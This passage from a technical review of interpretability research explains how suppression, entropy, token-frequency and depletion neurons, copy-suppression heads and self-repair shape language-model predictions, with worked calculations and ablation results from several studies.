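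The neurons' direct effects add up in the logits. A GeLU activation is never strongly negative, so a neuron that strongly raises the logits of years in some texts can hardly lower them in others. This might be why an ensemble also contains suppression neurons, which can lower those logits.

How much an ensemble helps depends on how similar the errors are. If each of $k$ estimates has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

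$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging ten estimates with uncorrelated errors reduces the variance to a tenth of that of a single estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.55 of the original, and if the errors are identical, it does not fall at all.

Gurnee and colleagues have some indirect evidence that the errors differ. They found many universal neurons that seem to respond to the same feature, but very few with nearly identical weights. They note that this fits the ensemble hypothesis, but could also occur if the neurons all respond to one common feature and each also responds to different, rarer ones.

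Lad and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They collected 24-token contexts, half of which continue with the suffix "-ing". They then took 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons for that suffix and trained linear probes to predict from the neurons' activations whether "-ing" came next. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs.

Among the probes trained on a single neuron, those trained on suppression neurons were the most accurate, and were about as accurate as the model's own predictions. This fits the finding that suppression neurons fire when their group is likely. Probes trained on several neurons did better than those trained on one, and those trained on sets of prediction neurons were more accurate than the model's average. This supports the ensemble hypothesis, because combining neurons wouldn't have helped if they all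 made the same errors.

However, the probe result doesn't show that the model combines the neurons in this way. A probe learns the best weights for a yes-or-no question, while the model's weights are fixed and have to work for every token in the vocabulary. This also makes the comparison with the model's accuracy uneven.

### What late suppression might do

Lad and colleagues think suppression neurons could sharpen the output distribution by lowering the probability of unlikely tokens, reduce the model's confidence in its top token, or delete information that later layers no longer need.

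Suppression can either sharpen a prediction, which lowers its entropy, or reduce the model's confidence, which raises it. The entropy, $-\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$, is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. In the earlier example with the logits 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "1970", "1984", "the" and "a", the entropy is 0.95. Lowering the logits of the two years by 1 raises it to 1.16, because they were the leading tokens. Lowering those of "the" and "a" by 1 instead reduces it to 0.77. The same suppression neuron could therefore sharpen the prediction for one text and flatten it for another.

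Lad and colleagues measured the entropy of the logit-lens prediction after every layer. In some models, including Pythia, it sometimes rises in the final layers, where suppression neurons are most common. They interpret this as the last layers correcting overconfident predictions. The rise seems inconsistent with the idea that suppression always sharpens the distribution, but the entropy depends on the whole residual stream, so other components in the same layers could also cause it. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* found no meaningful fall in entropy from one pass to the next in looped models, so repeating the layers doesn't keep sharpening the prediction.

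In all 11 models, the length, or norm, of the MLP layers' output vectors also grows with depth and peaks in the final layers. This is evidence that the late MLP layers make large changes to the residual stream, but it fits all three functions equally well. If suppression neurons delete information, their output should point against something already in the stream, and the norm doesn't measure direction.

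Most of this evidence is correlational. Suppression neurons become common at about the depth where MLP outputs become large and the prediction approaches its final form, but this doesn't show that the neurons cause the other two changes.

In *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad and colleagues deleted single layers by zero ablation and swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, and interventions on the early and final layers did the most damage. Deleting a layer removes its attention heads and all of its neurons, so this is causal evidence about the layer and not about suppression neurons. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, zeroing only the MLP also changed the predictions more in the final layers. This result is specific to the MLP, but an MLP still contains thousands of neurons.

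Swapping the last two layers ruined the predictions of Pythia models but left those of GPT-2 models largely intact, even though suppression neurons are concentrated at the end of both. The presence of these neurons alone therefore can't explain why the order of the last layers matters in Pythia. A more direct test would be to disable only the neurons that suppress one group of tokens, then compare the probability the model gives to that group with how often its tokens occur.

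### Entropy neurons

Researchers have done more targeted experiments on two other kinds of neuron that affect confidence. One is the entropy neuron, which acts through the normalisation scale. An example is the GPT2-medium neuron described earlier, which has large weights and affects the logits very evenly. Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in the preceding layer whose output weights point in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886). Raising this second neuron's activation lowers the scale and makes the model more confident on average.

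Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether entropy neurons depend on the normalisation scale. They mean-ablated each of six entropy neurons from the last layer of GPT-2 Small and each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, and measured how much the model's loss (the negative log probability of the correct token) changed over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the ablations while holding the scale at its original value.

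Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it removed a substantial part of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Direct effects calculated with a fixed scale therefore miss much of the entropy neurons' effect.

A neuron can change the scale while barely affecting individual logits if it writes along directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen such directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively along them. The neurons' output makes the residual stream vector longer, which increases $S$ but barely changes the ranking of the tokens. A suppression neuron can change the ranking because it lowers the logits of only some tokens. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in several other models, including Llama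 2 7B.

They also tested one of these neurons on repeated text, giving GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by a copy of itself. The model becomes much more confident in the second copy because it can continue the text by copying. When they stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first copy, the entropy of the predictions in the second copy fell by up to 70%. The neuron was evidently holding down the model's confidence there. The account of suppression neurons lacks this kind of causal evidence.

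### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also identified token frequency neurons, which change each token's logit roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. If $f_t$ is the frequency of token $t$, the change is approximately

$$\Delta\ell_t \approx c\,\left(\ln f_t - \overline{\ln f}\right)$$

where the bar stands for the average over the vocabulary. A positive $c$ favours common tokens and a negative $c$ favours rare ones. The idea behind this is that token frequencies are a reasonable guess when a model has little else to go on. In Pythia 410M, less confident predictions do tend to be closer to the frequency distribution.

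To find such neurons, they again mean-ablated neurons in the last layer and measured the change in loss. They then recalculated the loss after restoring the logits' component along the frequency direction, $\ln f_t - \overline{\ln f}$. For five selected neurons in Pythia 410M, this considerably reduced the ablation's effect, so these neurons act largely by shifting the prediction towards or away from common tokens.

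One of the neurons lowers common tokens and raises rare ones, which brings the prediction closer to the frequency distribution and makes it less confident. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model tends to overpredict common tokens, so lowering them corrects the prediction. This isn't a suppression neuron in the sense defined earlier, because its effect varies gradually over the whole vocabulary instead of being confined to one coherent group of tokens. The neurons that Geva and colleagues found to raise either very common or very unlikely tokens may be of the same kind.

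## Neurons that remove the information they read

The suppression neurons described so far lower the logits of tokens that might come next, but other neurons lower the logit of the token the model has just read. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found these neurons in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

The residual stream starts as a representation of the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one. Voita and colleagues argue that models explicitly remove the current token's identity along the way, as well as obscuring it with what later layers add. Researchers had mostly assumed that it was only obscured.

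### Token detectors in OPT

OPT's neurons use the ReLU activation function, which returns positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is therefore either active or adds nothing to the stream. Voita and colleagues ran the models on over 5 million tokens of text and looked for neurons that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. A neuron counts as a token detector if it passes three steps:

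1. Between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.
2. Keep only tokens that activate the neuron at least 95% of the times they occur.
3. The tokens that remain must together account for at least 95% of its activations.

Suppose a neuron fires 950 times: on 590 of the 600 occurrences of "weather", 195 of the 200 occurrences of "Weather", 150 of the 300 occurrences of "climate", and 15 times elsewhere. It passes the first step, because three tokens account for 935 of the 950 activations. The second step drops "climate" because the neuron fires on only half of its occurrences, depending on the context. The remaining two tokens account for only 83% of the activations, so the neuron fails.

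The 66B model has 5,351 token detectors. Most respond to variants of a single word that differ in capitalisation, ending or leading space. Different layers mostly cover different words. No layer detects more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers detect over 10,000.

Voita and colleagues multiplied these neurons' output weights by the unembedding to see which tokens each neuron raises and lowers most. One neuron in layer 5 fires on four variants of "weather". It raises "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow that word, and three of the five tokens it lowers most are variants of "weather". A neuron in layer 10 that fires on forms of "school" is a clearer case. It raises "district", "girl" and "boy", and the tokens it lowers most are all forms of "school".

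Over 80% of token detectors have output weights that point away from the tokens that trigger them. If the weights pointed in random directions, about half would. However, a neuron doesn't always suppress its trigger tokens the most. One neuron that fires on "he", "him" and "himself" has its strongest negative effect on forms of "his".

This evidence comes only from the weights. Voita and colleagues didn't ablate the neurons or test whether the current token becomes harder to recover from the stream after they fire. Suppressing "weather" immediately after "weather" might instead just stop the model from repeating the word, and Gerstner and Schütze describe the OPT neurons as suppressing repetitions. In a model with tied embeddings, we can't tell from the output weights whether a neuron erases the current token or prevents its repetition.

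### How token detectors differ from late suppression neurons

A token detector for "school" fires when the current token is "school", whatever is likely to follow, and removes information about that token. A late suppression neuron for years fires when a year is a plausible next token, even if the text so far contains no years, and makes the model less likely to predict one.

The two groups of neurons also sit at opposite ends of the model. Voita and colleagues concentrated their search on the first half of the network, where many neurons never fired on a sample of 20 million tokens and the rest fired rarely. In some layers of the 66B OPT model, more than 70% of neurons never fired. The second half has no inactive neurons. The 350M model has no inactive neurons in either half and no comparable specialisation. It also applies normalisation after each attention and MLP block, whereas the other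 OPT models apply it before.

GPT-2 has similar detectors. The most common type of universal neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found is the "unigram" neuron, which fires when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. Most of these neurons are in the first two layers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they add information to the token's embedding. That would be closer to the opposite of removal, though a neuron can add one thing and remove another, as the "weather" neuron seems to do.

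Later papers use the name "suppression neuron" for both the early and the late kind. The skew and kurtosis test can't separate the two kinds, since it uses only output weights and an early token detector could pass it. The neuron's depth and the texts on which it fires are better ways to tell them apart.

### How a neuron can remove part of the stream

We can calculate from a neuron's weights how much of a direction it removes. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be a unit vector in the residual stream, and suppose the stream has a component of 2 along it. If we ignore the normalisation and the neuron's constant, a neuron with input weights $\mathbf{d}$ and output weights $-0.7\,\mathbf{d}$ has an activation of 2. It adds $2 \times (-0.7) = -1.4$ along $\mathbf{d}$, which reduces the component from 2 to 0.6.

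More generally, let $p$ be the stream's component along the input weights and $\theta$ the angle between the input and output weights. If $p$ is positive and the activation function leaves positive inputs unchanged, the new component is

$$p' = p\,\bigl(1 + \lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\rVert\cos\theta\bigr)$$

A negative cosine therefore means the neuron removes some of what it reads. The amount also depends on the lengths of the two vectors. If the output weights were $-1.5\,\mathbf{d}$, the neuron would overshoot and turn a component of 2 into −1.

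The cosine also determines how much the neuron writes in other directions. Suppose the input and output weights both have length 1 and the cosine between them is −0.7. The component still falls from 2 to 0.6, but the neuron also adds a vector of length 1.43 at right angles to $\mathbf{d}$. This is how one neuron could both remove "weather" and promote "patterns".

Real neurons usually remove less than this calculation suggests. The neuron reads the stream after normalisation but writes to the unnormalised stream. If normalisation divides the stream by 5, the activation is only 0.4 and the component falls from 2 to 1.72. A negative constant $b_{\text{in}}$ reduces the activation further, and other neurons in the layer may add the same direction back.

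A neuron that removes the information it reads will remove whatever lies along its input direction, whichever component put it there. The weights alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the neuron is erasing a particular attention head's output, and testing this requires ablating the head.

### Input and output weights in GPT-2 and similar models

Gurnee and colleagues calculated the cosine between input and output weights for every neuron in GPT2-small, GPT2-medium and Pythia-160M. Among neurons that fire very often, almost all have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the model, and few are universal. The cosines rarely go beyond about ±0.8. Random vectors with this many dimensions have cosines close to zero, so values near −0.8 can't be due to chance.

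Gurnee and colleagues list this among the results they don't fully understand. These neurons can't be token detectors, which fire only on a few tokens. They may shrink certain directions of the stream on nearly all text. But even at a cosine of −0.8, the part of the output perpendicular to the input direction is 0.6 times as long as the whole output, so such a neuron also adds something new.

In some models, most neurons write against their input. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained three 405-million-parameter models with GeLU neurons. For each neuron, they found the direction in the residual stream that most increases its activation, averaged over many texts, and compared it with the neuron's output weights. The angle between the two was more than 90 degrees in 83.2% of neurons, up from half before training. Among the 16 neurons with the strongest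 relationship in each layer, positive or negative, the share was 98.5%.

A neuron with an angle just over 90 degrees removes almost nothing, so the 83.2% includes many weak cases. Even so, training evidently produces the pairing of input and output weights within each neuron. Oh and colleagues shuffled the output weights among a layer's neurons at several points in training and then resumed training. Each neuron's output weights moved back towards the ones it had before the shuffle, while its input weights barely changed. When the shuffle came early enough, the model's loss recovered completely even though the output weights had only partly returned, so a model can do equally well with somewhat different pairings.

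Oh and colleagues also reversed the output weights of neurons that write against their input, which shifted the predictions towards common tokens. Reversal is a stronger intervention than ablation. In the earlier calculation, reversing the neuron's output weights would raise the component from 2 to 3.4, whereas zero ablation would leave it at 2. The shift shows that the direction of the output weights matters, but not what the model would do if these neurons stopped removing what they read.

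Very little of this removal suppresses next-token candidates. About seven in ten neurons write against their own input, affect what later layers read and barely move the logits. Only one in twelve moves the logits by more than the cutoff Oh and colleagues chose, and five sixths of those are in the last quarter of the layers. Oh and colleagues leave open why so many neurons write against their own input. The opposition among the strongest pairs appears within the first few percent of training, and it doesn't appear when the tokens in the training text are shuffled.

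### Gated neurons

The neurons in GPT-2 and OPT have one set of input weights. Most newer models use gated neurons, which have two. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU, the most common variety. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the normalised stream, the activation of a SwiGLU neuron is

$$a = \text{Swish}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{x}) \qquad\qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

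The neuron still adds $a\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. Swish has nearly the same shape as GeLU, including the slight dip below zero. The other factor, $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{x}$, can take any value, so a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

This complicates the definition of a suppression neuron. Take a gated neuron with a token effect of −0.5 on every year. It looks like a suppression neuron, but whether it lowers or raises the logits of years depends on the text:

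| $\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ | $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ | Activation | Change in the logit of each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.64 | −1.32 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −2.64 | +1.32 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −0.40 | +0.20 |
| −1 | −1.5 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron like this in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The neuron's output weights point away from "when", which normally suggests suppression, but a negative activation reverses the effect. In a sample of 20 million tokens, its strongest negative activation was −6.14 and its strongest positive activation was 2.67, so it promotes "when" at its most active.

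The two small values in the lower half of the table can matter too. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) reports that language models handle syntax partly through negative inputs to the activation function in a small subset of neurons. Treating Swish or GeLU as ReLU hides this behaviour.

### Six classes of gated neuron

Gerstner and Schütze sorted gated neurons by what they do with the information they read. They used two cosines, one between the input and output weights and one between the gate and output weights. They treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value is above 0.5, a cutoff they call relatively permissive. The sign of the gate cosine doesn't matter, because reversing both the input and output weights flips that sign without changing the neuron's behaviour.

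| Class | Input–output cosine | Size of gate–output cosine | Neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 260 |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 122,347 |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | 847 |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | 12,483 |
| Proportional change | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 23,942 |
| Orthogonal output | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 192,377 |

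The counts include neurons that Gerstner and Schütze call atypical because the cosine between their gate and input weights doesn't fit the usual pattern for the class.

An enrichment neuron detects a direction and adds more of it, while a depletion neuron removes some of the direction it detects. In the conditional classes, the gate reads a different direction, which controls whether the neuron adds or removes anything. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, and the input direction determines the amount and sign. An orthogonal output neuron writes along neither the gate direction nor the input direction.

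Conditional depletion is the closest gated equivalent of the removal calculation above. If the input weights are $\mathbf{d}$ and the output weights $-0.7\,\mathbf{d}$, a component $p$ along $\mathbf{d}$ becomes

$$p' = p\,\bigl(1 - 0.7\,\text{Swish}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}} \cdot \mathbf{x})\bigr)$$

When the Swish factor is 1, a component of 2 falls to 0.6 and a component of −2 rises to −0.6. A ReLU neuron with the same input and output weights would leave the negative component unchanged. If the Swish factor is −0.2, the "depletion" neuron instead increases the component of 2 to 2.28.

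Depletion can promote a token. One conditional depletion neuron in OLMo-7B fires when words such as "today" or "nowadays" are likely but the residual stream points away from "these". The neuron removes some of that negative component, which promotes "these", a sensible continuation because it can begin the phrase "these days".

A depletion neuron in the last layer is harder to interpret. Its output weights point away from "again", and it often has strong positive activations where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that it stops the model from predicting "again" there. After "once", where "again" is plausible, the Swish factor is slightly negative and the neuron reinforces "again".

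### Where depletion occurs

Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 models with up to 9 billion parameters: four from the Llama family, two each from Gemma, OLMo and Qwen, and one each from Mistral and Yi. All use SwiGLU except the Gemma models, which use GeLU in place of Swish.

In all 12 models, the median cosine between input and output weights is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the final ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, which is typical, about a quarter of neurons write along one of the directions they read, rising to half in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these belong to the conditional enrichment class. Its few depletion neurons are mostly in the last layers. Conditional depletion is common only in some models, usually in the middle-to-late layers, and reaches 17% of neurons in layer 9 of 16 in OLMo-1B.

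This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in older models, where neurons that write against their input or trigger are common in the early layers. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that results for GeLU and ReLU models may not carry over to gated ones. Measuring only the weights could also explain part of the difference. Oh and colleagues point out that a gate that is usually closed can have a slightly negative average value, which reverses the neuron's average effect. In the first layers of OLMo-1B, neurons appear to amplify what they read when judged by their weights, but measurements on text show them working against it. In the last layer, the neurons with the strongest relationship between input and output mostly amplify on text, even though the depletion classes, which are based on weights, are most typical of late layers.

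Depletion neurons also aren't simply the gated version of late suppression neurons. Gerstner and Schütze found 410 suppression neurons in OLMo-7B, using a strict kurtosis threshold. Of these, 203 are orthogonal output neurons, 206 are proportional change neurons, one is a conditional depletion neuron and none are depletion neurons. Of the 847 depletion neurons, 187 count as prediction neurons.

These counts depend on a guess about the sign of each neuron's activation. Gerstner and Schütze assume that the activation is usually positive if the neuron's gate and input weights point in similar directions, and usually negative if they point in opposite directions. They describe this assumption as not very trustworthy, so some neurons may be misclassified. The 206 proportional change neurons write along the direction that their gate reads, so some of them may still cancel the prediction that activates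 them.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that late depletion neurons contribute to residual sharpening, the last of the four stages proposed by Lad and colleagues, because both occur at about the same depth. The study contains no ablations, but they planned to test this idea by ablating the neurons. The neurons' role in sharpening predictions remains a hypothesis until such a test separates their effect from that of the rest of the late MLP layers.

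## How later components erase what earlier ones wrote

A later component erases an earlier one's contribution if it partly cancels that contribution in response to it. Because erasure is a relation between two particular components, it can't be established from a neuron's weights alone. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* breaks erasure into three steps. One component writes to the residual stream, other components read and use what it wrote, and then an erasing component reads it and writes a negative version of it.

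Two components can oppose each other without any erasure. Suppose an early attention head detects that a text is a biography, and its output causes a later head to raise the logits of years and a neuron in the last layer to lower them. The neuron partly cancels the later head's contribution on every biography, but it would lower those logits just as much if that head didn't exist. Rushing and Nanda exclude such cases, in which one component drives two others that don't affect each other.

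The contributions rise and fall together in both situations, so comparing direct effects across many texts can't distinguish them. A more direct test is to ablate the later head on a single text, which leaves the early head still detecting a biography. If the neuron keeps lowering years by the same amount, it wasn't erasing the later head's output.

### Anti-erasure

Suppose an earlier component adds 1.0 to a token's logit and a later one, responding to it, subtracts 0.7. Together they add 0.3. If we zero-ablate the earlier component, the later one has nothing to cancel, so its contribution also goes to zero. The logit falls by only 0.3, although the earlier component's direct effect fell by 1.0. Self-repair is therefore −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

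The table compares this case with two others. In all three, the earlier component has a direct effect of 1.0, which the ablation removes.

| Relation between the components | Later component's direct effect, normal run | Later component's direct effect, ablated run | Change in the logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −0.7 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Opposition driven by a third component | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.0 | 0 |
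| Backup | 0 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

A backup component does little in the normal run and replaces some of the lost contribution after we ablate the earlier component. Erasure and backup produce the same self-repair, so we need the later component's direct effect in the normal run to tell them apart. The earlier component matters more when the later one is a backup, because the model normally gets its full contribution of 1.0. With erasure, the model gets only 0.3 even in the normal run, and the ablation shows fairly accurately how little of the contribution survives.

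### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of compensation in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements missing their endings. For example, the correct continuation of "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" is "baseball".

They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The unembedding-based measure is the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's most probable token. The ablation-based measure is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with its outputs from 15 other prompts (resample ablation). They expected ablation to have at least as large an effect as the direct effect, because it removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers that use the output. In most layers and on most prompts, ablation had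 a smaller effect. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct effect, ablated one layer, and recorded the effects again. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 raised the token's logit much more than before, while the other later attention layers barely changed. They named this kind of backup, in the sense used above, the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

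The late MLP layers, by contrast, lowered the logit of the most likely token in the normal run. They lowered it less when the attention layer was ablated and no longer promoted that token, which is anti-erasure. Ablating a layer changes nothing upstream of it, so a shared upstream cause can't explain the MLPs' response, though the effect may reach them through other layers in between.

These examples come from only a few prompts. McGrath and colleagues therefore ablated each layer in turn on all 1,209 prompts and added up the resulting changes in the later layers' direct effects. This total compensation was closely related to the ablated layer's direct effect only for intermediate layers. Ablating an early layer changes the output a lot even though the layer has almost no direct effect, and a very late layer has few layers after it to compensate.

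The relationship was strongest for attention layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. On average, compensation was incomplete for every layer after layer 13. It was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Its source also changed with depth. Changes in attention played a considerably larger role after ablations in the earlier layers. By layer 22 the MLPs' response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 it made up nearly all of the compensation. Compensation there therefore came mostly from reduced erasure and hardly at all from another attention layer taking over.

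Backup behaviour was earlier attributed to dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a model and so might train it to work without them. Chinchilla shows backup behaviour but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may sometimes damage components by accident, which would have a similar effect, but they call this conjecture.

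McGrath et al. ablated whole layers, each of which combines many heads or thousands of neurons. They also followed only the most probable token, and asked whether tracking more tokens would show that the late MLPs recalibrate the prediction. Rushing and Nanda later traced part of the MLPs' response to individual neurons.

### Copy suppression

The best understood case of erasure involves an attention head. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head L10H7 in GPT-2 small. The name means head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero, which puts it in the second-to-last layer. After "All's fair in love and", the head works as follows:

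1. Earlier components raise the logit of "love", which has already appeared in the text.
2. L10H7 directs its attention to the earlier occurrence of "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". This leaves more probability for other tokens, including the correct one, "war".

A suppression neuron's output weights determine which tokens it can lower, but L10H7 can lower almost any token in the vocabulary if that token occurs earlier in the text.

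McDougall and colleagues tested the last two steps using the head's weights. Some of these weights determine where the head attends, and others determine what it writes when it attends to a token. To test the writing, they calculated how attending to each token in the vocabulary would change every logit. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell the most.

To test what the attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 looks for, McDougall and colleagues used a token's unembedding vector to represent a residual stream in which the model predicts that token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the head attended most strongly to the same token elsewhere in the text. This result is ambiguous because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a head that simply looks for copies of the current token might also pass the test. The match was much weaker when they replaced the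 unembedding vector with a representation of the current token, which indicates that L10H7 responds specifically to predictions.

They also looked at ordinary web text, sampling from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of its total benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, the model was predicting a token from the context, the head attended to that token, and the token was among the ten the head lowered most. For example, in a text about Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head lowers the prediction of another "Adobe", which makes the correct token, "passwords", more likely.

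### How much of the head's behaviour this explains

To estimate how much of L10H7's work is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that output they kept only the part that lowers the token itself. They measured how far this moved the model's predictions from normal, using the KL divergence, and compared the result with mean-ablating the head's entire direct effect:

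$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect. This figure compares the average divergence when only copy suppression is kept with the average divergence when the head is removed. For example, divergences of 0.023 and 0.100 would give 77%. The share rose to 88.1% for the 1% of predictions that depend most on the head. Restricting only which tokens the head could draw on preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only what it could write preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained behaviour lies in what the head writes.

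The experiment keeps the head's actual attention to the selected tokens, so it shows what the head does but doesn't predict how strongly the head will do it on a given text. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain that strength.

*Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al., 2025) gives further evidence that such heads suppress copying in general. Strengthening heads that favour a fact the model has learned over a contradictory claim in the prompt can also inhibit correct facts, which would be surprising if the heads only targeted false claims.

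### Copy suppression and self-repair

McDougall and colleagues measured self-repair on the indirect object identification task. In a typical example, John and Mary go to the store, and the model should complete "Mary gave a bottle of milk to" with "John". In GPT-2 small, three heads called name movers do most of the copying of "John" to the output. Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, then lower the score of "John" because the model is predicting it and it appears earlier in the sentence. On this task they work against the correct answer, but not strongly enough to change the model's answer.

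After ablating the name movers, McDougall and colleagues calculated how much each later head changed its contribution to the difference between the "John" and "Mary" logits. L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of the total compensation. Almost all of their compensation was copy suppression, because on this task the name movers entirely determine how much the two heads suppress.

Much of the remaining compensation came from backup heads, which also copy names but attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it. Ablating the name movers therefore weakens erasure by L10H7 and L11H10, which attend less to "John" and lower its logit less. It also makes the backup heads attend more to "John" and raise its logit more.

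The two kinds of head respond to partly different signals. When McDougall and colleagues removed the unembedding direction of "John" from the changes reaching the backup heads, most of those heads behaved much as before, so something else in the name movers' output must control them. L10H7 and L11H10 depend only partly on the unembedding direction, so saying that they respond to the predicted token is a simplification even on this narrow task.

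Self-repair can also compensate for lost suppression. When L10H7 suppresses a token, L11H10 has less left to suppress, so ablating L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress more. This interaction accounts for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the model's loss.

McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker cases in the Pythia models, but have no comparable account of how those heads work. The 39% figure applies to one task in one small model, so it is weak evidence of how much self-repair comes from copy suppression elsewhere.

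### Why a model might learn to suppress copying

McDougall and colleagues suggest several reasons why heads like L10H7 might form. One is that suppression might correct overconfidence, since raising an already high probability reduces the loss only slightly if the prediction is right but increases it sharply if the prediction is wrong. Removing L10H7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Another is that a model may first learn to repeat words from the context indiscriminately and later learn to suppress this repetition.

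Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found this order of events in the Pythia models. They tested the models on the same kind of sentence at many points during training. In one example, Mary and John go to the store and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", so the correct name is "Mary". Early on, the models preferred the repeated name. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name over the repeated one only 31.7% of the time, even though its predictions on ordinary text steadily improved.

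A set of attention heads was partly responsible. Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with their averages on sentences without a repeated name, which raised the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" by 0.80 in the 160M model. The effect was smaller but in the same direction in the 410M and 1B models. When they changed the name the heads were reading, the heads promoted the new name, which is good evidence that they copy the name they read.

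The head that most strongly suppresses the repeated name in the fully trained 160M model gave less than 1% of its attention to that name at this early stage. Its suppression developed as the model recovered. Transplanting the corresponding head's final weights into the early checkpoint produced 35% to 68% of the improvement reached by the end of training, depending on model size.

This supports the idea that copying comes first, but the order alone doesn't show that copying caused the suppression to develop. For the later head's effect to count as erasure, the head would also have to respond to the copying heads' output. The Pythia head suppresses the wrong name, whereas L10H7 in GPT-2 small suppresses the correct one.

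### Compensation in proportion to the signal

An ordinary ablation experiment compares only two states of the model, so it can't show whether a later component responds in proportion to the earlier signal or switches on once the signal is gone. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) varied the signal gradually to distinguish these possibilities.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers paired every true statement with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact, and set these core neurons to values between their activations on the two statements. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the normal activation, 0 is the midpoint between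 the two, and −1 is the activation on the opposite statement.

For each later component, they measured how much it supported the correct answer at each dose. This measure includes indirect effects, unlike the direct effects discussed so far. Within the range from −1 to 1, most components roughly followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

If $\gamma$ is negative, the component opposes the core neurons' signal. With $\gamma = -0.7$ and $\text{own} = 0$, it contributes −0.7 in the normal run and 0 when the signal is gone, as in the erasure row of the earlier table. With the same $\gamma$ and $\text{own} = 0.7$, it contributes 0 in the normal run and 0.7 when the signal is gone, as in the backup row. On this account, erasure and backup can be the same response to the signal, combined with different values of $\text{own}$. A component that looks inactive in the normal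 run may already be opposing the signal, with its own contribution cancelling the effect.

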